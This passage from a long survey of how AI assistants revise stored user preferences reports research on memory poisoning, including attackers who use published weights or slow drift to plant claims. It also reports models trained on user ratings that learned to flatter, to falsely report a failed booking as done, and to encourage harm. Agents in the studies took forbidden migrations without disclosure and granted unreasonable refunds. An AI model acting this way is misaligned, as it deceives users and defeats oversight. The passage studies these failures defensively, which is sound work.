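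The table compares CAPTURE with four alternatives. Recency RAG favours the newest entries, and StateMem replaces a contradicted entry but keeps its history. Provenance-only is the source check. The supervised Transformer is a simpler learned system trained on the same labels as CAPTURE. The "preferred" column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the system's answer to one from the same model without memory, with ties counted as half.

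| System | Preferred | Genuine changes followed | Misleading remarks accepted | Planted claims followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency RAG | 63.8% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| StateMem | 66.1% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Provenance-only | 61.5% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Supervised Transformer | 69.3% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 71.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE followed 83.5% of genuine changes, slightly fewer than the newest-wins system, which accepts almost everything. CAPTURE's main advantage is that it made far fewer false changes without being much slower to make genuine ones. The genuine changes it missed were mostly ones that users hinted at but didn't state.

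CAPTURE was also better at narrowing an old belief when a user had different preferences in different situations, doing so in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for StateMem. But the source of a claim still mattered. CAPTURE followed 14 percentage points more of the planted claims without provenance, and 22 points more without the gate.

CAPTURE asked a question in 7.8% of turns, just under its limit of one in twelve. Of the questions it asked, 79% were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases that called for a question. Without questions, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of planted claims it followed rose by 5 points. The simulated users answered correctly 92% of the time, but real users may be less reliable or may ignore the question. Deciding whether a question is worth the interruption requires a separate calculation.

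### Training labels explain much of the gain

The supervised Transformer achieved most of CAPTURE's improvement over StateMem. It had the same labels, conversation history, elapsed times and choice of six actions as CAPTURE, but no memory layers and no continuous model of time between events. Compared with StateMem, it gained 3.2 points in the "preferred" column, against CAPTURE's 5.4, and reduced planted claims by 18.9 points, against CAPTURE's 23.3. CAPTURE's own design accounts for the remaining differences of 2.2 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.9) and 4.4 points (1.9 to 7.0).

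Labels may not explain all of the simpler system's gain, because StateMem could not quarantine a claim, narrow a rule or ask a question. In a version of StateMem that could ask questions, the "preferred" score was 1.5 points higher and the share of planted claims it followed was 4.3 points lower.

Labels are hard to obtain outside a simulation because a company generally does not know which changes in its users are genuine. In the simulation, the program that generated the conversations set which changes were genuine. Even there, independent human annotators agreed with the program's choice of action in only 83.6% of 720 events.

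### Tests outside the benchmark

To test CAPTURE on real conversations, Hossain and colleagues asked 40 people to use an assistant without long-term memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, the participants marked every preference that the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to one context or wrong. The researchers then replayed the saved histories to each system, adding six planted claims per person that the participants never saw. When a system asked a question, it received the answer implied by the participant's label.

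In the replay, the judge preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without memory 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for StateMem (a difference of 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 8.0). CAPTURE followed 12% of the planted claims, compared with 28% for StateMem and 15% for the source check. The intervals for CAPTURE and the source check overlap widely, at 7 to 18% and 9 to 22%, so it is unclear which is more secure. The replay also leaves out preferences the software failed to extract, and three weeks is a short time to observe lasting changes.

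A second test used HorizonBench, an independent benchmark with 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months. It contains no planted claims, so a newest-wins policy should do well. The newest-wins system scored about the same as CAPTURE on revising beliefs (0.79 versus 0.78) but lower on resolving contradictions (0.58 versus 0.72). The earlier tests of overwriting showed a similar pattern.

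### An attacker who adapts

CAPTURE lost its security advantage against a simulated attacker who used its published weights to choose wording that the gate was likely to accept. The share of planted claims that it followed rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. For the source check, which does not depend on wording, the share rose only from 20.0% to 22.1%. The 2.6-point difference between the two systems under this attack is not statistically significant (−1.9 to 7.2). CAPTURE followed a larger share of genuine changes in the main test, 83.5% against 74.1%, but a developer who cares most about planted claims would have little reason to choose it over the simpler check.

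Attackers without inside knowledge did less damage. Twelve outside testers who knew only that they were targeting a personalised memory wrote 240 planted claims. CAPTURE followed 18.3% of these and the source check 26.3%. CAPTURE's advantage over the source check therefore seems to depend partly on attackers not having the weights.

Slow attacks are a problem even without the weights. In the main test, about 21% of the successful attacks repeated a small shift over many turns. Such a sequence closely resembles gradual drift, so a learning rate tuned to follow real drift quickly would also follow these planted claims. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of slow attacks.

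## Which rules should good results not overturn?

Good results should not overturn a prohibition such as "Never migrate the database without approval." If an agent moves the data to a new system without asking and everything works, that success does not show that the rule has lapsed. The methods described so far treat a durable rule as a belief that results can support or weaken, which suits predictions such as "This user likes short answers." A run of rejected short answers is evidence against that rule.

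### Predictions and prohibitions

Many prohibitions guard against rare but serious failures, so breaking one will usually cause no harm even when the rule is necessary. Suppose that one in 200 unapproved migrations destroys data. Twenty in a row would still succeed about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰). If an agent initially thought this risk and no risk were equally likely, 20 successes should lower its belief in the risk only from 50% to 47.5%.

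If a data loss wastes 300 hours of work and an approval takes 15 minutes, the agent would need more than 300 successful migrations before skipping approval saved time on average. Gathering that evidence without approval would mean taking the risk that the rule exists to prevent. If the risk is real, 300 unapproved migrations would destroy data 1.5 times on average.

A prohibition may also specify who makes a decision. The manager may want to approve migrations because of a contract, an audit or a product launch that the agent knows nothing about. A successful migration provides no evidence about any of these.

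The wording of a note often does not reveal which kind of rule it is:

| Stored note | As a prediction | As a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| "Use the test server" | Tests run faster there. Slow runs count against it. | The live server is off limits. Only its owner can change this. |
| "No client emails after five" | Clients rarely answer in the evening. Quick replies count against it. | The user has forbidden late emails. Quick replies are irrelevant. |
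| "No nuts" | The user dislikes them. An order for almond cake counts against it. | The user has an allergy. The cake may be for a guest. |

A system needs to store each rule's type and author along with its text. If the agent wrote "no client emails after five" after the user rejected one late email, the note is only a guess about what the user would forbid. The user's later behaviour can be evidence against that guess, but asking the user is safer than sending another late email to find out. Silence after an unapproved action is even weaker evidence of permission, because the user may not know what the agent did.

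### Prohibitions also go out of date

A team might require approval for migrations because its database has no backups, then later start backing it up every hour. An agent that never questions the rule could keep requesting pointless approvals for years. Lin and colleagues concluded from their trading tests that current methods cannot consistently tell an obsolete rule from one that still applies.

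The person who set a prohibition can change it. The agent can report that the manager approved all 60 requests last year without changes, that each took four hours, and that backups now run hourly. The manager may then drop the rule, limit it to large migrations, or explain why it still matters. The agent can gather this evidence and rehearse a migration on a copy of the database without breaking the rule.

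This reply is weaker if the author has left the company or nobody reads the agent's reports. It would help with both problems to assign each prohibition to a role, such as the head of the database team, and set a date for its review. Emergencies are harder, because waiting can also cause permanent damage. A team can write exceptions in advance, such as letting the agent disconnect a server during an attack, but it cannot foresee every case. Some outdated prohibitions will therefore cause harm before anyone changes them. Even so, if the agent could repeal prohibitions by itself, they would offer little protection in the cases people wrote them for.

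### Why good results can mislead

Results can also mislead about rules that do make predictions, because the available measure may not capture what the user wants. Flattery is a clear example. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In the study's 2025 preprint, which covered two of the experiments, participants also rated the flattering answers as better, so an assistant that learned from those ratings would learn to flatter. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

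People's behaviour can differ from what they would want on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Of these, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a belief in a government plot. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common pattern was users seeking such confirmation and building on it. A system that counted long conversations and return visits as successes would record these as good results.

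Harm may also appear after the system has stopped monitoring for it. In 0.018% of conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. This is probably an underestimate, since someone who regrets following the advice may never return to say so. An average can also hide rare harms. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, severe losses of ability tended to occur in a small number of an agent's learning histories, so average performance could improve while a few copies of the agent became much worse.

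### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

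OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these effects, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

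Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked fine, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour by talking to it, said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its researchers had discussed the risk.

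OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the numbers were favourable and the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call". Its Model Spec, a written standard for how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. That standard applies whether or not users like flattery, so a test showing that users liked the model could not establish that the model met it.

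OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend after the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The later post announced changes to the review of new models:

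- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B test looks good.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Tests for flattery become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes explain known limitations, including those of minor updates.

These changes let human judgment override good ratings. The posts contain no data on how well the new process works. The case also concerns an update for all users, whereas an assistant that adapts its memory to one person has no expert testers or comparison group.

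### Training on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated the danger in simulation the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that such behaviour was acceptable.

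When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and give it to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what such training can produce but not how often it would happen in a product.

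Later work at Meta with real users found milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly to predict and obtain "Love" reactions, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot could attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. A moderate weight on these reactions in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and a higher weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. With too much weight on the reactions, the model learned to end replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

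The "Love" predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Whenever a system correctly applies a prohibition, the result can therefore look bad. The researchers needed a separate safety score to counteract this.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

An agent can make the same mistake without further training if it saves its successes and consults them later. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had begun to associate refunds with high ratings after granting one unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating, though the company that paid for the refunds had no part in the rating.

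The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings. Leading models, including GPT-5, chose actions that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. They never did so without the record. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, but left the misleading ratings in the agent's memory.

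Successes can also come from situations that a rule does not cover. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a model to use a programming tool for difficult mathematics. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool, and skipping the tool avoided a small penalty. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%. The rule about hard problems was a prediction that results could have refuted, but these results came from easy problems.

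The same researchers trained agents not to collude with one another in a game. When collusion was easy, early successes spread and collusion increased again over three rounds. When it required six of the eight agents to cooperate, or all eight, early failures discouraged it. In these games, the training held best when agents gained nothing by breaking the rule.

Storing more refusals is only a partial solution. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Adding experiences of refusal reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse too much. A record of a refusal does not include the rule that applied or the rule's limits, so the agent may also refuse harmless requests.

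### When user memory contradicts a developer's instructions

Prohibitions can also lose out when two legitimate sources disagree. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested conflicts between stored user preferences and skills, the written procedures that developers supply. The benchmark has 52 scenarios, with 13 in each of four groups:

- facts, such as which server address to use
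- procedures, such as which command clears a cache
- format, such as a one-sentence confirmation or a 300-word report
- permissions, where the user's memory forbids an action and the skill requires it

In one example of a permission conflict, the memory forbids database migrations without the user's approval, while the skill requires an immediate migration if the database structure does not match. The user's request favours neither side. Pandey ran each scenario three times on three models with downloadable weights, under three conditions. Of 1,404 planned runs, 1,383 produced a usable result.

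The table shows how often each model followed the skill, as a percentage of the runs with a clear winner. The three numbers are for runs with the memory nearer to the request, with the skill nearer, and with the memory nearer plus an instruction that skills take "absolute and total precedence".

| Model | Facts | Procedures | Format | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 / 69 / 41 | 48 / 76 / 36 | 39 / 21 / 65 | 77 / 95 / 92 |
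| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 / 90 / 87 | 84 / 91 / 92 | 32 / 15 / 83 | 97 / 97 / 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88 / 97 / 100 | 94 / 100 / 100 | 87 / 87 / 97 | 28 / 23 / 90 |

The order of the text affected the outcome, although order doesn't indicate which source has authority. Moving the skill nearer to the request made all three models more likely to follow the skill on facts and procedures. Most individual shifts are within the margin of error. If the six comparisons were independent, all six shifts would go in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, but they share models and scenarios, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests. On format, the move made the two Llama models less likely to follow the skill, and Pandey has no explanation for this.

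The models differed most on permissions. Without the added instruction, Llama-3.3-70B took the forbidden action in 97% of runs, while GPT-OSS-20B avoided it in at least 72%. GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill in most other conflicts, so it was probably being cautious about the action rather than deferring to the user's memory. The benchmark has no cases in which the skill forbids something that the memory allows, so it cannot confirm this.

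The model did not disclose the conflict in 89% of all runs. It mentioned the conflict while carrying out the task in 5.1% of runs and stopped to ask in 5.9%. When it acted through a tool, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. *Operative Contexts* uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for the danger that an agent acts on the wrong information and the user cannot see it. If the agent ignores a prohibition and the user never finds out, the user cannot object.

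The 89% may overstate the problem. A program searched the replies for certain words and could have missed some explanations. The test also appears to end with the tool call, whereas many agents report to the user after the tool has finished. Pandey wrote and reviewed all the scenarios alone, and the models tested are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. But agents in other tests also tended not to raise conflicts. When Yang and colleagues gave agents conflicting personal records that the available evidence could not reconcile, the agents were weakest at asking for clarification.

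### Does a stated order of precedence help?

A developer could try to settle such conflicts in advance by telling the model which source to follow. Pandey added such an instruction, and the two stronger models followed the skill more often in nearly every group. But Llama-3.3-70B still went against the instruction in 13% of factual conflicts and 17% of format conflicts. The smallest model followed the skill less often on facts and procedures than it had without the instruction, though these drops could be due to chance.

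On permissions, the instruction was harmful where it took effect. GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28% of runs without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction also made the model less open about conflicts, reducing the share of all runs in which it stopped to ask from 20% to 7%. The instruction did not mention safety or irreversible actions, and a developer might well add it just to stop disagreements about server addresses.

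More detailed rankings are also hard for models to follow. Pandey cites ManyIH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark with up to 12 levels of authority. The best of the ten leading models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only 42.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, compared with a reported score above 99% on tests with two levels.

Even a model that obeyed perfectly would need a sensible ranking, and a ranking by source alone is too crude. If skills always win, a developer's routine procedure can override a user's prohibition. If memory always wins, an old habit can override a security requirement. It is better to rank by the kind of rule:

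1. Prohibitions come first if someone with the authority to set them has done so and has not withdrawn them. Fixed safety limits, such as the one in CAPTURE, also belong here.
2. The user's current instructions apply within those limits.
3. Learned predictions fill in whatever remains, and recent results can change them.

If one authorised source forbids an action and another requires it, Pandey treats holding back as the safer default, because the system can usually still act later but may not be able to undo a completed action. This is reasonable for deleting records or emailing clients. It is less convincing for an urgent security update, where delay may cause the loss. An attacker could exploit the default by planting a false prohibition, such as "never install updates from this supplier". The system therefore has to check the source of a prohibition as carefully as the source of a permission.

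Software outside the model can enforce the most important prohibitions. If the migration tool runs only with a valid approval, neither the order of the text nor a record of past successes can override that requirement. Pandey also suggests a program that compares the retrieved memories with the skills before the model reads either, and asks the user to resolve any contradiction. The benchmark did not test such a program. It would have to recognise contradictions between differently worded rules, and it could annoy users if it asked about every disagreement over format.

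## When is it worth asking a person?

An agent must ask a person about changing a prohibition, because only someone with the authority to set the rule can change it. But the agent may revise a learned prediction, such as "this user wants long, detailed reports", by itself, so it should interrupt the user only if the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Decision theory gives a condition for when asking is worthwhile, which applies both to clarifying questions and to human review of proposed changes.

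### The basic condition

Suppose that keeping an outdated rule and revising a valid one are equally bad, and that each costs one unit. Let *p* be the probability that the user's preference has changed, κ the cost of a question in the same unit, and ε the probability that the answer is wrong. The expected losses are:

- *p* for keeping the rule,
- 1 − *p* for revising it,
- κ + ε for asking and then doing what the answer says.

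If the system decides without asking, its chance of error is *e*, the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It should ask when κ + ε is less than *e*. Hossain and colleagues proved this for a system deciding whether a claim is genuine or planted, and the same arithmetic applies to a rule that may be out of date. Because the system can ask, its expected loss never has to exceed κ + ε, even when the evidence is confusing.

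In the running example, suppose that asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a wrong decision, and that the user's answer is wrong 5% of the time. The threshold is then 0.15, so the system should ask whenever *p* is between 15% and 85%. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a 2% prior and a rise in the rejection rate from 10% to 60%, and adds a seventh draft that the user also rejects. In each row, the system has not asked yet.

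| Draft | Outcome | Probability of a change | Chance of error without asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected | 11% | 0.11 | Keep |
| 2 | Rejected | 42% | 0.42 | Ask |
| 3 | Accepted | 25% | 0.25 | Ask |
| 4 | Rejected | 66% | 0.34 | Ask |
| 5 | Accepted | 47% | 0.47 | Ask |
| 6 | Rejected | 84% | 0.16 | Ask |
| 7 | Rejected | 97% | 0.03 | Revise |

Asking a person is worthwhile from the second rejection through the sixth draft, though only barely by the sixth. After the seventh, the system can revise the rule without asking. Asking is the best choice across a wide range of probabilities. Four of the five sets of assumptions considered earlier for the six drafts give a probability between 29% and 84%, and asking is best in all four. Revising without asking is best only under the set with a 10% prior, which gives 97%.

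The formula assumes that the system always follows the user's answer. The system could instead treat the answer as one more piece of evidence, which Hossain and colleagues note can only reduce the error. If the user replied "no, I still want long reports" after the seventh draft, and such replies were wrong 5% of the time, the probability of a change would fall from 97% to 62%. A system that only counted evidence would still shorten the reports, so the question would have been pointless. But a user's answer about their own preferences is also an instruction, and an assistant that asked and then ignored the reply would soon lose the user's trust.

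The proof also gives limited support for asking, because it assumes that every answer is equally likely to be correct, whatever the history. It also defines a genuine change partly by what the user confirms, which is what the question is meant to find out. Hossain and colleagues therefore conclude from it that a question that places little burden on the user can improve on any decision made without one, but not that real users answer accurately.

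### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Suppose the user forwards the reports to an auditor who needs the detail, so that wrongly dropping the rule does 20 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it. Revising the rule without asking then has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *p*), which is lower than the expected loss from keeping the rule only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%.

After the seventh draft, *p* is 97%, or 0.969 before rounding, and the expected losses are:

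- keep: 0.97
- revise: 20 × 0.031 = 0.62
- ask: 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.969 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.031 × 20 = 0.18

Asking a person is now the best choice at the point where the system could previously act alone. The last two terms are the losses from a wrong answer, which either keeps an outdated rule or drops a valid one. Revising the rule without asking is best only above 99.2%, and reaching that level would take one more rejection.

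The higher stakes also make early questions less useful. The system should now keep the rule without asking while *p* is below 56%. After the second draft, for example, *p* is 42%, and a "yes" from the user would raise it only to 93%, still below the 95% needed to revise the rule. Neither answer would change what the system does.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generalises this calculation to any number of possible answers and actions. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and picks the question with the highest total, or acts without asking if no total is above zero. With equal losses and six drafts, revising the rule now would be right 84% of the time and following the answer would be right 95% of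 the time, so the question is worth 0.11, just above the 0.10 penalty for asking it.

A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. This ignores the stakes, since 84% confidence may be enough for choosing a font but far too low for choosing a medicine. CAPTURE has the same weakness, because it asks when the probabilities of its six possible actions are spread too evenly, however serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. However, the method relies on the language model to estimate its own uncertainty and predict the user's answers, and errors in either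 make the calculation less reliable.

A question can also be informative without being useful. The assistant may be unable to predict whether the user wants blue or black headings, so asking gives it more information than a question about length when the answer is probably "yes". But the colour hardly affects whether the user accepts the report. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) selects questions by how much they are expected to improve the task, minus a penalty for asking, instead of by how much information they provide.

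### Waiting for more evidence

Under the basic condition, keeping the rule is a final decision. In practice, a system can keep the rule for one more draft, see how the user reacts and then decide again. Waiting is therefore a third option, besides asking a person and acting on the current evidence.

With equal losses and six drafts, *p* is 84%. There is a 52% chance that the user will reject the next long draft. A rejection would raise *p* to 97% and let the system revise the rule with a 3% chance of error. Otherwise, *p* would fall to 70%, and the system should ask, at an expected loss of 0.15. The average loss after waiting is 0.52 × 0.03 + 0.48 × 0.15, or about 0.09, compared with 0.15 for asking now. Waiting is therefore better if, for a user whose preference has changed, the loss from one more long draft is less than about 0.07 units.

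After only two drafts, waiting has no such benefit. A third rejection would raise *p* from 42% to 82% and an acceptance would lower it to 25%, but the system should ask in either case. Waiting would only delay the question and risk another unwanted report.

Waiting is also a poor choice for a rule that the assistant applies only twice a year, or when the next mistake could delete records. When delay would do little harm, the assistant can wait for a better moment to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research from 2004 and 2008 in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task and how long they took to recover. A question would probably disrupt the user less if they were already reviewing a report than if they were in the middle of a meeting.

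### Why the price should rise with each question

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question. This is reasonable for a single rule, but an assistant with 200 rules could find 20 questions in a week that each seem worth asking but together would exhaust the user. People also tend to answer later questions less carefully, so both κ and ε should rise with the number already asked.

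Suppose, as an arbitrary example, that the first question of the day adds 0.10 to the expected loss and each further question adds 0.05 more than the one before. With equal losses, the question after the sixth draft is worth asking only if it is the first of the day. If it were the second, the threshold would rise to 0.20, above the 0.16 chance of error. With the auditor's reports, the question after the seventh draft reduces the expected loss by 0.54, not counting what asking adds, so it would be worth asking even as the ninth of the day.

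Raising the threshold for asking after each question filters out minor questions and still lets important ones through. A fixed daily limit would be simpler but could block an urgent question after several trivial ones. CAPTURE instead keeps its threshold constant, at a level chosen to limit questions to at most one turn in twelve on average. An assistant can also ask fewer questions by asking about a shared cause. If a user's office address, manager and working hours all seem out of date, the answer to "Have you changed jobs?" may settle all three.

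### The reject option and learning to defer

Researchers in statistics and machine learning study a similar choice, which they call classification with a reject option. For example, a program that reads handwritten postcodes can decline to classify an unclear digit and leave it to a clerk. Under Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, the program should decline when its chance of error is greater than the cost of declining. This is the same as the asking condition if the clerk never makes mistakes, or if the cost of declining already includes the clerk's mistakes.

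Learning to defer allows for a person being more reliable in some cases than in others. The system trains on the person's past decisions as well as the correct answers, and learns which cases the person handles better. For example, a user may nearly always be right about the preferred length of a report but know little about whether a server update is safe. If the user's answers about updates are wrong 30% of the time and asking carries a penalty of 0.10, the system should ask only when its own chance of error is above 0.40. At a 35% chance of error, it should act alone or, better, find someone who knows more about servers.

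The drawback is that the system needs many examples of the person's decisions, with a record of which turned out to be right. A hospital where several doctors read the same scans may have thousands of examples. An assistant with one user has few, and for matters of taste, the user's later reactions may be the only way to check the answer.

### Why a confident system does not ask

All of these methods rely on the system's own estimate of its chance of error. If the system has stored a note that the user wants long reports and treats that note as certain, it will estimate its chance of error as zero and find no question worth asking, even if the note is wrong for every report it affects.

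Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, studied this failure at Meta, Princeton University and Duke University. Their system, PAHF, works in three steps:

1. Before acting, it searches its memory for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the memory does not settle it, the system asks the user and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, its memory and any answer.
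3. If the user corrects the action, the system stores the correction and updates the old note.

For example, a user called Avery asks the system for their favourite drink. The system has no record of it, so it asks and learns that it is herbal tea. Later, Avery switches to coffee and makes the same request. The memory now contains a clear answer, so the system brings tea without asking and learns of the change only when Avery corrects it.

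The researchers proved that this problem remains even when the threshold is set well. Suppose the user's preference switches once during *T* tasks, at an unknown time, with every time equally likely, and the requests look the same before and after. A system that never uses feedback on its actions gets no evidence of when the switch happened. Even if it knows that a switch will occur and chooses the best moment to change its behaviour, it makes at least about *T*/4 mistakes on average. In 100 tasks, that is about 25 mistakes, compared with about 50 for a system that never changes its behaviour. A system that is corrected after its first mistake makes only one.

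A system that knows nothing about a new user and relies only on feedback after it acts would have to learn each preference by making a mistake, so feedback cannot replace asking questions first. Liang and colleagues proved that asking *k* questions, each with *m* equally informative answers, reduces the chance of error on an ambiguous task to at most 1/*m*ᵏ. For instance, two questions with four answers each leave at most about a 6% chance of error. Both proofs assume that every answer is true and every correction reveals the right action.

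### What the PAHF experiments found

The experiments had two settings, one with household and office tasks for a simulated robot and one with online shopping. In the first, 40 simulated users each gave the agent 30 tasks per phase, and in the second, 20 users gave it 45. There were four phases:

1. The agent started with an empty memory and learned each user's preferences.
2. The researchers tested it on new tasks without feedback.
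3. They changed the users' preferences and repeated the original tasks, so the agent could learn again.
4. They tested it on new tasks with the changed preferences.

In the robot tasks, the researchers reversed each user's preferences. For example, a user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. In the shopping tasks, they reshuffled which product features each user liked. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly in the two tests.

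| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Feedback after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It was confident in the notes it had stored and rarely asked again, although it was often wrong. The pattern was the same with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, as the agent, which scored 35.1% with questions only, 77.1% with feedback only and 78.8% with both.

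The shopping results are less clear. The agent that could only ask questions improved after the change, though it still finished 14 points behind PAHF. It may have improved because each product had several features and the agent could ask only one question per task, so its notes had gaps that gave it a reason to keep asking.

Once the agent received corrections, asking questions added little to its final success rate after a change. The difference was 0.5 points in the robot tasks, which is within the margin of error, and 3.4 points in the shopping tasks. Questions helped mainly earlier, when the agent was still learning and could avoid mistakes by asking.

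All the users were simulated, and they corrected the agent's mistakes far more reliably than real users would. PAHF filters out remarks such as "thank you", but Liang and colleagues say it does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Its updates would therefore be vulnerable to the temporary exceptions and planted claims described earlier. Also, when real people's preferences change, they seldom reverse completely.

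### Making a confident system ask in time

Feedback after an action can correct a system only once it has made at least one mistake. Serving the wrong tea once does little harm, but the first mistake with the auditor's reports or in deleting records may already be serious.

An assistant can reduce this risk by adjusting its confidence based on results and elapsed time. In the running example, two rejected drafts raised the probability of a change from 2% to 42%, which was enough to justify a question even though the stored note was clear. Making this adjustment requires a change-detection test outside the model, since the note contains no sign of the problem.

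When a rule produces few results, the assistant can use elapsed time to decide when to ask about it. Suppose a preference has a 2% chance of changing each month. After nine months without any evidence, the probability that it has changed at least once is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 0.17. This is above the threshold of 0.15, so the assistant should ask before applying the rule again. An annual reminder would have much the same effect, but the assistant would also ask about rules that recent results had already confirmed.

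### When the evidence supports no single answer

In the PAHF tests, each task had one correct action. Yang and colleagues instead built a benchmark, TANGLE, in which the stored evidence does not settle what the assistant should do. Its 541 cases cover 40 invented people and three types of conflict:

- **Context (193 cases).** Greg, a seasonal firefighter, usually drinks only on Fridays and Saturdays. But he drank on a Wednesday before a day off and refused on a Friday before an early equipment check. What he does depends on whether he works the next day, which his question about drinking leaves out.
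- **Oscillation (121 cases).** Ethan, a retired accountant, has started recording every expense three times. He stopped after three weeks, two weeks and ten days, and each time went back to a weekly look at his bank balance. He now asks for a budgeting system he can maintain.
- **Sources (227 cases).** Elena wants clear medicine instructions for her daughter's daycare. A clinic record says the child must not have ibuprofen. Elena says that the paediatrician recommended it, and suspects that the clinic has mixed up two patients.

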